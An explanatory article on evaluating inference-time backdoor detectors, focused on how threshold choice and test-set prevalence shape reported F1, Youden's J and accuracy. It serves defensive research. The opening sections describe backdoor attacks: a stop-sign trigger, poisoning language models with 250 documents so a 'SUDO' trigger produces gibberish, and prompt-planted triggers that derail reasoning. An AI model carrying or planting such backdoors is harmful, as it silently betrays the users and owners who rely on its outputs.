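# Choosing detection thresholds when comparing inference-time backdoor detectors

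## Backdoor detectors, detection scores and thresholds

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a machine-learning model, usually by tampering with its training data. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but does what the attacker wants when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The owner does not know the trigger, so tests on ordinary data do not reveal the backdoor.

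In *BadNets*, an early demonstration of a backdoor, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained an image model to recognise US road signs. They added pictures of stop signs with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, to the training data and falsely labelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model without the backdoor, so a buyer who checked only accuracy would have accepted it.

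The same attack works on language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 250 poisoned documents mixed into the training text (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Each document contained ordinary prose, then the trigger, then random tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The trigger was the word "SUDO", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*. Every model learned to write gibberish after the trigger and coherent text without it. The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable to a language model. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 was already enough to visibly break the text.

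A triggered input is any input that contains the trigger. The backdoor fires when the model does what the attacker intended, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which it fires. For the yellow square, the ASR is 90.3%, the share of triggered stop signs that the model read as speed limits. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues built a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. Its ASR is the share of generations with the trigger in which the language changes.

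### Detection while the model is in use

An inference-time detector checks individual inputs or outputs while the model is in use, and can block a triggered input even if nobody has repaired the model. Other defences inspect the training data and remove suspicious examples, or scan a finished model and return a single verdict on it.

Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* that a defender who cleans training data has both clean and poisoned examples, and succeeds if the model trained on the remaining data is accurate and safe. An inference-time defender instead receives a fixed model, cannot see the data it was trained on, and has to judge each query without having seen a triggered one before.

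In *STAR*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) use "inference-time backdoor" to mean an attack delivered in the prompt. The attacker plants a trigger in the system instruction or the user's message to steer the model's step-by-step reasoning to a wrong answer. The attack leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so scanning them would not reveal it. STAR, the detector they propose, compares how probable each reasoning step is with and without the prompt. It is also an inference-time detector, but in what follows "inference-time" describes only when the detector works, not how the backdoor was introduced.

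### Four detection scores

Most inference-time detectors combine a scoring rule with a threshold. The scoring rule, which differs greatly between detectors, gives each input a number called the detection score. If higher scores mean more suspicious inputs, the detector flags an input when its score exceeds the threshold.

STRIP, which Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, designed for images, exploits the strength of the trigger. The detector blends the incoming image with N randomly drawn clean images (100 in most of the experiments) and runs the model on every blend. Take a handwritten 8. Blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, it draws varying predictions from the model. Stamp on the same 8 a small square that the attacker has tied to the digit 7, and the model answers 7 for every blend. STRIP measures this variation by entropy. If the model gives blend n the probability yₙᵢ of belonging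 to class i, then

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ.

A blend contributes 0 bits if the model is certain of its prediction and 1 bit if it splits its probability evenly between two digits. Low entropy suggests a trigger, so the detection score in the orientation used here is −H. STRIP assumes that the trigger works on any image. Gao and colleagues also built a backdoor meant to fire only on some classes. It fired on 98.2% of triggered images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of triggered ships and 12.4% of triggered trucks. They consider STRIP unable to detect such backdoors when the defender has no triggered samples to study.

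TeCo uses only the model's predicted label. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) observed in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* that noise, blur and other corruptions degrade a model's performance on clean images at similar rates. On triggered images, some corruptions break the backdoor at low severity, while others hardly affect it. TeCo therefore applies 15 corruptions to the input, each at severities 1 to 5, and records the first severity at which the label changes, or 6 if it never does. The score is the standard deviation of the 15 recorded numbers. If the label changes at severity 3 under eight corruptions and at severity 4 under the other seven, the score is 0.50. If it changes at severity 1 under eight and never under the other seven, the score is 2.49, the maximum. One input can require 75 extra runs of the model.

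*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) looks for the trigger in the text itself, on the reasoning that an inserted trigger word disturbs the flow of a sentence, as "cf" does in "I really love cf this 3D movie". It computes the perplexity p₀ of the sentence with GPT-2, a small public language model, then deletes each word in turn and computes the perplexity pᵢ of what remains. The suspicion score of word i is the fall in perplexity, fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ. If the sentence had a perplexity of 400 with "cf" and 90 without it, "cf" would score 310. Deleting a word that belongs in the sentence may raise the perplexity and give a negative score.

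The original version of ONION deletes the words whose score exceeds the threshold and passes the rest of the sentence to the model, without classifying the whole input as poisoned or clean. To use it as a detector, one must reduce the word scores to a single number per input. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) does this by treating a large change in perplexity as a sign that the text is poisoned. The largest fall in perplexity over all words is a natural choice for this number.

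*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) detects backdoors from the model's unusually high confidence in its output. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples with one fixed target sentence and training passes over the data three times, the model sees that sentence 3,000 times and each clean example three times. It learns the sentence so well that, once the backdoor fires, it predicts each token with near certainty. In ordinary text, the model's confidence drops where several continuations are plausible. ConfGuard counts consecutive output tokens to which the model gives a probability above 0.99, restarts from zero at any other token, and raises an alarm when the count exceeds 10. The detection score is therefore the length of the longest such run, and the threshold is 10. The 0.99 cutoff is part of the scoring rule, so changing it changes every score. Because ConfGuard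 stops generation at the alarm, an evaluator who wants results for higher thresholds has to let the model continue generating.

These scores are measured in bits, severity levels, perplexity points and tokens. A threshold of 1 would be strict for one detector and meaningless for another, so any comparison has to be based on the errors each detector makes.

### From scores to error rates

Consider a detector that gives every input a score of 1, 2 or 3, and a test set of 10 triggered and 90 clean inputs. The triggered inputs are the positives here, whether or not the backdoor fires on them.

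| Score | Triggered inputs | Clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 81 |

With a threshold of 2.5, the detector raises an alarm only at score 3; with a threshold of 1.5, it also raises one at score 2. For each threshold, the confusion matrix counts how many of the 100 inputs are true positives (triggered, alarm), false negatives (triggered, no alarm), false positives (clean, alarm) and true negatives (clean, no alarm). The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

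| | Threshold 2.5 | Threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 6 | 9 |
| False negatives | 4 | 1 |
| False positives | 2 | 9 |
| True negatives | 88 | 81 |
| True-positive rate (TPR) | 6/10 = 0.60 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | 2/90 = 0.02 | 9/90 = 0.10 |
| Precision | 6/8 = 0.75 | 9/18 = 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Youden's J | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The TPR is the share of positives that raise an alarm, and the FPR is the share of clean inputs that do. Together they are the detector's operating point at that threshold. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR), and Youden's J is TPR minus FPR. The stricter threshold has a slightly higher F1, but the looser one has a much higher J.

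Precision and F1 also depend on prevalence, the share of positives among the inputs tested, which is 10% here. With 90 triggered and 90 clean inputs, the operating point at threshold 1.5 would give 81 true and 9 false positives, and precision would rise from 0.50 to 0.90. Published test sets are often split about evenly. For the image dataset CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues tested on 10,000 clean and 9,000 triggered images, and Wang and colleagues used equal numbers of triggered and clean inputs in their test sets.

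The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from strictest to loosest. In the example it runs from (0, 0) through (0.02, 0.60) and (0.10, 0.90) to (1, 1). The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, with ties counted as half. The 10 triggered and 90 clean inputs form 900 pairs. The triggered input scores higher in 771 of them and ties in 114, so the AUROC is (771 + 114/2)/900 = 0.92. The AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold, so it does not give the TPR or FPR at the threshold a defender uses.

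Abbreviations for error rates can differ in meaning between papers, so it helps to check each paper's definitions. Gao and colleagues use false rejection rate (FRR) for the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects, which is the FPR, and false acceptance rate (FAR) for the share of triggered inputs that it accepts, which is 1 − TPR. In Liu and colleagues' tables, the FRR and the share of backdoored data rejected add up to 100%, so the FRR there is the share of triggered inputs that the detector misses.

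### Three uses of data

An experiment uses data in up to three roles before it yields any such numbers. Some detectors need data to fit the score. FreqDetector, a competitor of TeCo, is a neural network that searches an image's frequency spectrum for traces of a trigger. Liu and colleagues trained it on all the clean training images, 50,000 for CIFAR-10. STRIP needs clean images to blend with each input. TeCo needs no data at this stage.

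Setting the threshold is a separate use of clean data from computing the score. The clean inputs used to set it form the calibration set, which must be kept apart from the test data. Liu and colleagues call TeCo free of extra data because its score requires none, but they grant that finding the most suitable threshold does, at least in theory. Practice varies even for a single score, such as ONION's. Qi and colleagues tuned ONION's threshold on a validation set, making it as small as the model's accuracy on normal text allowed. For its comparison, *WeDef* (2022) held out part of its ground-truth data to set the threshold. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) used a threshold of 0, so any word whose removal lowered the perplexity at all was suspect.

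Testing a detector requires data labelled as clean or triggered. In best-threshold reporting, the evaluator uses these labels to try every threshold on the test set and gives each detector's result at the threshold that maximises a chosen score. Liu and colleagues define their F1 this way, as the maximum over all possible thresholds, and state that it measures optimal performance. Fixed-threshold reporting gives results at a threshold set before anyone scored the test data, and without using its labels. Gao and colleagues come close to this when they choose a target FPR, such as 1%, and derive the threshold from the entropies of clean images. The FPR measured on fresh clean data may then differ from the target.

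In the small example, best-threshold reporting by F1 gives 0.67. A defender who had set the threshold at 1.5 in advance would get 0.64 from the same detector on the same inputs. The difference is the calibration loss, which is 0.02 when computed from the unrounded scores (2/3 − 9/14).

The size of that loss in practice depends on what the defender knows when setting the threshold, and researchers assume different things about this. Xian and colleagues assume the defender has a small clean sample, 1,000 inputs by default, from the same distribution as the clean training data. Gao and colleagues also assume some clean images but no triggered ones, since an attacker is unlikely to provide them. Park and colleagues assume the defender has no clean samples either. A defender with only clean inputs could estimate the FPRs in the table above, 0.02 and 0.10, but not the other rates. The TPRs depend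 on a trigger the defender has never seen, and precision and F1 also depend on how often the attacker will use it.

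## Which threshold each score picks when it is maximised

In the small example above, F1 was highest at threshold 2.5 and Youden's J at threshold 1.5, for the same detector and data. The thresholds differ because the two formulas weigh a false alarm against a missed trigger differently, and we can calculate the weights exactly.

### The likelihood ratio

Imagine an evaluator who starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step. Each step adds the inputs with one more score value s to the alarms. The triggered inputs among them raise the TPR, and the clean ones raise the FPR. The ratio of the two increases is the likelihood ratio,

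L(s) = f₁(s) / f₀(s),

where f₁(s) is the share of triggered inputs that have score s, and f₀(s) is the share of clean inputs that have it (for a continuous score, these are densities). It is also the slope of the ROC curve at that threshold. In the small example, L is 27 at score 3, 3.9 at score 2 and 0.11 at score 1.

A step raises Youden's J if it adds more to the TPR than to the FPR, that is, if L(s) is above 1. The best threshold for J is therefore where L falls to 1. Balanced accuracy, the mean of TPR and 1 − FPR, equals (J + 1)/2, so it has the same best threshold.

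Accuracy is the share of all inputs that the detector judges correctly. At prevalence p it equals p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR). A step adds p × f₁(s) to accuracy and subtracts (1 − p) × f₀(s), so the best cut is at L = (1 − p)/p. This is 1 when half the test inputs are triggered, 9 at 10% prevalence and 99 at 1%. The small example has a prevalence of 10%, so score 2, with an L of 3.9, is above the cut for J but below the one for accuracy. Accuracy is 94% with alarms only at score 3, and 90% with alarms at score 2 as well.

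Accuracy treats both errors as equally bad. If a false alarm costs c_FP and a missed trigger costs c_FN, the expected cost per input is p × c_FN × (1 − TPR) + (1 − p) × c_FP × FPR. It is lowest where

L = (1 − p)/p × c_FP/c_FN.

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) gives this rule for classifiers in general, and *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (de Paula, Mouriño and Domingues, 2026) derives it for medical tests. A defender who expects 1% of requests to be triggered, and who considers a missed trigger 20 times as bad as a false alarm, should set the threshold at 99/20, or about 5.

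By the same formula, the cut at 1 that maximises J is right at prevalence p only if a missed trigger is (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm. The two errors are equally bad by this ratio when half the inputs are triggered, but a missed trigger is 99 times as bad at 1% prevalence and 999 times as bad at 0.1%. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, doubts that such a ratio reflects what decision-makers want, since it changes with the population and not with their preferences. But Smits sees a use for J in screening for rare diseases, where a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. The counterpart here would be a detector whose alarm only sends a request to a second, slower check.

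### The cut for F1

In counts, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Suppose a step adds *a* triggered and *b* clean inputs to the alarms. The numerator grows by 2a. In the denominator, 2TP grows by 2a, FP grows by b and FN shrinks by a, a net increase of a + b. The fraction rises if the ratio of these additions, 2a/(a + b), is larger than the current F1, or in other words if

a/(a + b) > F1/2.

The left side is the posterior probability that an input with this score is triggered. F1 is therefore highest when the threshold is set where this probability equals half the best attainable F1, as *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves. In the small example, 3 of the 10 inputs with score 2 are triggered, so their posterior probability is 0.30. Raising alarms only at score 3 gives an F1 of 0.67, half of which is 0.33. Because 0.30 is below 0.33, also raising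 alarms at score 2 lowers F1 to 0.64.

Bayes' rule turns this into a cut on the likelihood ratio. If F is the best attainable F1, the cut is at

L = (1 − p)/p × F/(2 − F).

The first factor is the cut that maximises accuracy, and the second is never above 1, so the best threshold for F1 is never stricter than the best threshold for accuracy on the same data. When half the test inputs contain the trigger, the best threshold for F1 is also never stricter than the best threshold for J.

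The factor F/(2 − F) plays the same role as the cost ratio c_FP/c_FN in the previous formula, so maximising F1 amounts to minimising an expected cost in which the weight of a false alarm depends on how good the detector is. A false alarm counts 0.90 times as much as a missed trigger for a detector with a best F1 of 0.95, but only 0.56 times as much for one with a best F1 of 0.72. An evaluator who reports both detectors at their F1-best thresholds therefore penalises false alarms less for the weaker one.

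### What the derivations assume

A cut on the likelihood ratio L is equivalent to a threshold on the detection score only if L rises with the score. De Paula and colleagues prove that a single best threshold exists under this condition. The condition can fail because a clean message full of typing errors could get a higher ONION score than most triggered messages, which would make L fall again at the top of the scale. A search over thresholds would still find the best single threshold, but a rule that flagged only a middle range of scores might do better.

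The derivations also treat f₀ and f₁ as known, but on a finite test set the maximum partly reflects sampling error. Scores that take only a few values, such as ConfGuard's run lengths, may have no threshold exactly at the ideal cut. The results apply to entropies and perplexities too, because the scores do not have to be probabilities.

A result found at one prevalence applies at another only if f₀ and f₁ stay the same while p changes. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption for medical diagnosis, where a disease often produces the same signs whether it is rare or common. This assumption is less safe for backdoors, because another attacker may use a different trigger, which would change f₁.

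### One detector at several thresholds

Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 on clean inputs and 2 on triggered inputs. The likelihood ratio at score s is then L(s) = exp(2s − 2). This ratio rises with s, so each cutoff L corresponds to one score threshold, t = 1 + ½ ln L. The TPR is Φ(2 − t) and the FPR is Φ(−t), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

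J is highest where L = 1, which is at t = 1, halfway between the two means. The TPR there is 0.84 and the FPR is 0.16. *Hit Selection Using SSMD-Based Machine Learning Performance Metrics in High-Throughput Screening Assays* (2026) gives the general result that TPR and 1 − FPR are equal at the J-best threshold of two normal distributions with the same variance. The F1 threshold has no closed formula because F appears on both sides of the equation, but it can be found with a few rounds of substitution.

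| Score maximised | Prevalence | Best threshold | TPR | FPR | Score reached | False alarms per 10,000 clean requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's J | any | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.159 | 0.68 | 1,587 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.159 | 0.84 | 1,587 |
| Accuracy | 1% | 3.30 | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 0.99 | 5 |
| F1 | 50% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.200 | 0.84 | 1,996 |
| F1 | 10% | 1.69 | 0.62 | 0.046 | 0.61 | 456 |
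| F1 | 1% | 2.47 | 0.32 | 0.0067 | 0.32 | 67 |
| F1 | 0.1% | 3.12 | 0.13 | 0.0009 | 0.13 | 9 |

The F1 thresholds agree with those that Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, calculated for two normal distributions this far apart. Their thresholds are likelihood ratios of 3.97, 18.93 and 68.95 at prevalences of 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

In the example, the threshold that maximises F1 on a half-triggered test set flags a fifth of clean inputs. A service with a million clean requests a day would have to block or review about 200,000 of them. Researchers who fix the FPR in advance choose far lower values. *TED-LaST* (2025), which detects triggered inputs to image models, uses an FPR of 5% and calls it acceptable in practice. *IDEA* (2026), a detector for agents that operate graphical interfaces, targets 1% and 0.5%. The detector in the example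 would catch 64% of triggered inputs at an FPR of 5% and 37% at 1%, but readers can't work out either figure from its F1 of 0.84.

The threshold also transfers badly to a setting with fewer attacks, even when the detector and both score distributions stay the same. At 1% prevalence, 100 of 10,000 requests are triggered. With a threshold of 0.84, the detector catches 88 of them and raises 1,976 false alarms, so only about 4% of alarms are genuine and F1 is 0.08. With a threshold of 2.47, it catches 32 and raises 67 false alarms, and F1 is 0.32.

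Holzmann and Klar object to F1 for the opposite reason. As positives become rarer, the F1-best threshold rises without limit and the TPR approaches zero, so maximising F1 eventually favours a classifier that ignores the rare class. They also object to a fixed threshold of 1, because it takes no account of rarity, and propose modified scores whose thresholds rise with rarity only up to a chosen bound. For a defender, though, raising fewer alarms when attacks are rare may be reasonable, depending on how much harm a successful attack does, which F1 does not take into account.

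Some researchers use these rules to set a detector's threshold as well as to report results. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, scan whole models for backdoors and choose the threshold that maximises J on a pool of clean and poisoned models they trained themselves. They prefer J to F1 because J suits unbalanced data and accounts for true negatives. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) describes another model scanner, whose threshold maximises F1 on a separate set of models. *BlackMirror* (2026), a detector for text-to-image models, has a threshold chosen for a high F1 "while keeping FPR acceptably low". A high F1 on a balanced test set does not guarantee a low FPR, so the 2 conditions are both needed.

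### What a rule that ignores its input scores

A score is easier to interpret alongside the value that a useless detector would get. A rule that flags a random share q of all inputs has a TPR and an FPR of q, so its J is 0 for every q. Its F1 is 2pq/(p + q), which grows with q, so the rule maximises F1 by flagging everything, for an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). Lipton and colleagues prove that flagging everything also maximises F1 for any classifier whose scores carry no information.

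| Score | Best rule that ignores the input | Its value | At 50% prevalence | At 10% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's J | any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | always give the commoner verdict | the larger of p and 1 − p | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| F1 | flag everything | 2p/(1 + p) | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Expected cost (lower is better) | always give the cheaper verdict | the smaller of p × c_FN and (1 − p) × c_FP | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

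The expected cost figures use 1 for both error costs. Ferrer recommends dividing a detector's expected cost by the value in the table. A result above 1 means that a constant verdict would have had a lower expected cost.

On a half-triggered test set, an F1 of 0.67 is therefore no better than flagging every input. On the CIFAR-10 test set of Liu and colleagues, slightly less than half of which is triggered, flagging every input gives an F1 of 0.64. A weak detector can therefore have a respectable-looking F1. If the triggered scores in the example had a mean of 1 instead of 2, the F1-best threshold at 50% prevalence would be −0.08. The detector would flag 86% of triggered inputs and 53% of clean ones, and its F1 would be 0.72.

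A usable threshold can have a lower F1 than flagging every request. On a test set where half the requests contain the trigger, the original detector at an FPR of 1% has an F1 of only 0.54, although 97% of its alarms are genuine. Flagging every request would give an F1 of 0.67.

The same problem affects averages over several test sets if the sets differ in prevalence. Lipton and colleagues consider the average F1 over two labels, one with a prevalence of 50% and one with 10%. Going from uninformed to perfect predictions on the rarer label raises the average by 0.41, but doing so on the more common one raises it by only 0.17. An average over attacks with different shares of triggered inputs would also weight the attacks unevenly.

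### Raising F1 by changing the test set

Precision equals p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR), where p is prevalence. At a fixed threshold, precision and F1 both rise with prevalence, so an evaluator can raise a detector's F1 by adding positives to the test set or removing clean inputs from it.

Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, showed this with a standard anomaly detector, a one-class support vector machine with default settings. It learns only from normal samples and scores new ones by how unusual they are. They used three public datasets, Arrhythmia (14.6% anomalies), Thyroid (2.5%) and Kddcup (19.7%), and averaged the results over 100 runs.

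They began with a conventional split, using 20% of the data for testing and deriving the threshold from the training data. They then moved the anomalies left over from the training set, which the detector could not learn from, into the test set, and set the threshold so that the number of alarms equalled the number of anomalies. Next they reduced the test share to 5%, which removed clean samples from the test set but no anomalies. Finally, they searched the test set for the threshold that maximised F1.

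| F1 under each procedure | Arrhythmia | Thyroid | Kddcup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional split, threshold from training data | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Training anomalies added to the test set | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Test share cut to 5% | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| F1-best threshold on the test set | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| *Flagging every sample in the final test set* | *0.87* | *0.51* | *0.91* |

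The AUROC changed by no more than about 0.01 on any dataset, so the detector had not become better at telling anomalies from normal samples. Most of the gain in F1 came from the composition of the test set, and searching for the best threshold added only 0.02 to 0.03.

The class shares explain the last row of the table. By the final step, anomalies make up about 77%, 34% and 83% of the three test sets, which raises both the detector's F1 and the F1 from flagging every sample. On Arrhythmia, the detector's F1 of 0.89 is barely better than flagging every sample. Kddcup looked like the hardest dataset under the conventional split and the easiest under the last two procedures.

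Fourure and colleagues found that papers on anomaly detection often leave the data split or the source of the threshold unclear, and that some compare their own F1 with figures obtained under a different procedure. Ferrer likens comparing F1 across datasets with different prevalences to comparing accuracy with balanced accuracy, because a change in prevalence changes the weight of each error and therefore what the score measures. For expected cost, Ferrer proposes measuring the two error rates on the unaltered test data and using the prevalence expected in use in the formula. If a paper reports TPR and FPR, an evaluator can do the same for precision and F1 without collecting a new test set.

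## The upward bias from choosing the threshold on the test data

In the experiment by Fourure and colleagues, searching the test set for the best threshold raised F1 by 0.02 to 0.03. Part of such a gain can be real, because the new threshold may separate the two groups better. The rest comes from choosing a threshold that happens to suit the particular inputs in the test set.

Suppose two thresholds both have a true J of 0.50, and chance moves each measured J up or down by 0.05, independently and with equal probability. An evaluator who picks one threshold in advance measures 0.50 on average. One who measures both and reports the higher result gets 0.55 three times out of four and 0.45 otherwise, which averages 0.525. On fresh data, the chosen threshold averages 0.50.

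The same holds for any number of thresholds. Let t* be the threshold with the highest true J. At a threshold fixed in advance, the measured TPR and FPR are sample proportions, so they equal the true rates on average, and the measured J at t* equals its true J on average. The highest J in the sample is at least as high as the J measured at t*, so on average it is at least as high as the true maximum. On fresh data, no threshold has a higher expected J than t*. The reported J therefore tends to be too high, and the chosen threshold tends to do worse than t*. F1 is a ratio, so its sample value is not exactly right on average even at a fixed threshold, but choosing the threshold with the highest sample F1 biases the result upwards in the same way.

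This bias also inflates the calibration loss. Even if a defender set the threshold at exactly t*, the best threshold on the test set would still beat it on average, so the calibration loss would look positive although nothing was wrong with the calibration.

### The best J of a useless detector

The bias is easiest to calculate for a detector whose scores carry no information, because its true J is 0 at every threshold and any measured J above 0 is due to chance.

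J at threshold t is the share of clean inputs at or below t minus the share of triggered inputs at or below t. This is the vertical gap between the two cumulative distributions at t. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) identifies the maximum gap as the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which statisticians use to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. The one-sided version applies here because only gaps in the expected direction count.

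Suppose the test set has n clean and n triggered inputs with continuous scores, so that there are no ties. As the threshold moves from above the highest score to below the lowest, it passes the inputs one at a time. Each triggered input raises J by 1/n and each clean input lowers it by 1/n, so J traces a path that starts and ends at 0. If the detector is useless, every order of triggered and clean inputs is equally likely, so the best J is the highest point of a random path.

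Cui, Li and Liu (2025), in *Crossing the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Boundary*, count the paths that reach a height of r/n with a mirror argument. Take such a path and, from the moment it first reaches r/n, swap all its later ups and downs. The path now ends at 2r/n instead of 0, so it has n + r ups and n − r downs. Every path with that end point comes from exactly one original path, which gives

P(best J ≥ r/n) = C(2n, n − r) / C(2n, n),

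where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With three clean and three triggered inputs there are 20 possible orders. The path reaches 1/3 in 15 of them, 2/3 in 6 and 1 in a single one. These are the probabilities of 0.75, 0.3 and 0.05 that Greene and Wellner (2015), in *Finite sampling inequalities*, list for this case. The average best J is their sum divided by 3, or 0.37, for a detector that knows nothing.

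For large n, the probability that the best J reaches r/√n approaches exp(−r²). The mean of a non-negative quantity is the area under its tail probability curve, and the area under exp(−r²) from 0 upwards is √π/2, or about 0.886. The average best J is therefore about 0.886/√n, or 0.63 × √(2/n).

| Clean inputs, and as many triggered | Average best J, exact | 0.63 × √(2/n) | Best J that one useless detector in ten reaches |
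|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.084 | 0.089 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.048 |
| 10,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0089 | 0.015 |

A J of 0.15 is thus weak evidence on a hundred prompts per class but strong evidence on ten thousand. J alone does not show how strong the evidence is because, as *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) points out, the Youden index measures the size of an effect and does not adjust for sample size.

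If the two groups differ in size, 2/n becomes 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, with n₁ triggered and n₀ clean inputs. The smaller group contributes the larger term. With 100 triggered and 10,000 clean inputs, the average best J is still about 0.06, so adding clean data, which is usually easier to get, lowers it only a little.

The bias is smaller for detectors that work, because only thresholds near the true peak can give the highest measured J. For the earlier detector with normal scores and means of 0 and 2, the true maximum J is 0.68. Under a large-sample approximation, the measured maximum exceeds this by an average of about 0.03 with 100 inputs of each kind, and about 0.002 with 10,000. On fresh data, the threshold chosen in the smaller test achieves a J about 0.01 below the true maximum. Reporting J at the best threshold on small tests therefore tends to inflate the scores of weak detectors more than those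 of strong ones, which narrows the measured gap between them.

The threshold is noisier than the score. In the same example, its standard deviation is about 0.22 with 100 inputs of each kind and 0.05 with 10,000. A hundred times the data therefore narrows the spread less than fivefold, compared with tenfold for most statistical estimates. *Semiparametric Inference of the Youden Index and the Optimal Cutoff Point* (2020) cites a proof that this slow convergence is general for thresholds estimated directly from the raw sample. It happens because J is nearly flat around its peak, so thresholds some distance apart have almost the same true J, and random variation in the sample determines which one is chosen.

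### What happened with a depression questionnaire

Medical researchers have measured the bias on real data. The PHQ-9 is a nine-item questionnaire that doctors use to screen for depression, and a higher score means more symptoms. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 had major depression according to a diagnostic interview, and treated this pool as the whole population. J was highest in this population when a score of 8 or more counted as positive, with a sensitivity (the medical name for TPR) of 80.4% and a specificity (1 − FPR) of 82.0%.

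They then drew 1,000 random samples from the pool at each of four sizes, treating each sample as a separate published study. In every sample, they found the cutoff with the highest J and recorded its sensitivity and specificity in that same sample.

| Participants per sample | Range of "optimal" cutoffs | Overestimate of sensitivity, in percentage points | The same with the cutoff fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
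| 100 | 2 to 21 | 6.4 | −0.8 |
| 200 | | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| 500 | | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 5 to 11 | 1.8 | −0.1 |

None of the deviations in the last column is distinguishable from zero. The participants, questionnaire and sample sizes were the same in both columns, so the overestimate comes from choosing the cutoff on the same data used to estimate sensitivity. Mean specificity stayed within one point of the true value throughout. A sample of 100 contains only about ten people with depression, so sensitivity varies more by chance than specificity does, and choosing the best cutoff can inflate it more. Even the samples whose best cutoff was 8 overestimated sensitivity on average, because a cutoff is more likely to be chosen in a sample where chance makes it look better than it is.

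At 100 participants the overestimate of J was 7 points, while the formula for a useless test with ten positives and 90 negatives gives roughly 20 points. The PHQ-9 is far from useless and has only a few dozen possible scores, and both facts reduce the bias.

The scatter in the cutoffs has misled researchers. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, with a median of 194 participants. In 76% of them the best cutoff differed from the standard one, and in 40% of those studies the researchers recommended their own cutoff for their population. The resampling shows that such differences arise even when every sample comes from the same population. Sampling variation may also explain why the best threshold on a small test differs for each backdoor attack, although thresholds can also differ between attacks for real reasons.

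### What makes the bias larger

Averaging over several attacks does not reduce the bias if each attack has its own threshold. Suppose an evaluator tests a useless detector on seven attacks, each with its own 100 clean and 100 triggered prompts. If the evaluator picks the best threshold for each attack, the average of the seven J values is about 0.084, the same as for one attack, because averaging reduces random errors but not a bias that all the values share. With one best threshold for the pooled 1,400 prompts, J would be about 0.033. Liu and colleagues choose the best threshold separately for each test. Their main comparison covers up to seven attacks on five datasets with two models each, for a total of 68 thresholds per detector.

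Trying several versions of the score on the test data adds to the bias from choosing the threshold. For example, trying ten values in place of the 0.99 cutoff in Wang and colleagues' ConfGuard amounts to trying ten detectors, each at its own best threshold. Designers of detectors that read a model's internal activations can choose among dozens of layers. If ten versions of a useless score were independent, the best J among them would average about 0.16 on 100 inputs of each kind, nearly twice the figure for one version. For 100 versions, it would average about 0.22. In practice, neighbouring layers or cutoffs give similar scores, so the true inflation is between the figure for one version and the figure for the same number of independent versions.

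The method with more settings benefits more from choosing the threshold on the test data. If two detectors were equally useless, but one had a single score and the other had ten independent versions, the second would appear better by about 0.08 on the small test. A reader would think its underlying idea was better, when the gap came only from searching more versions. This is likely to happen in practice because researchers usually try many versions of their own method and run competitors as published. Giving every method the same amount of tuning would remove most of the advantage. To a smaller extent, a detector with a continuous score also gains more than one with only a few possible scores, because it has more thresholds to search.

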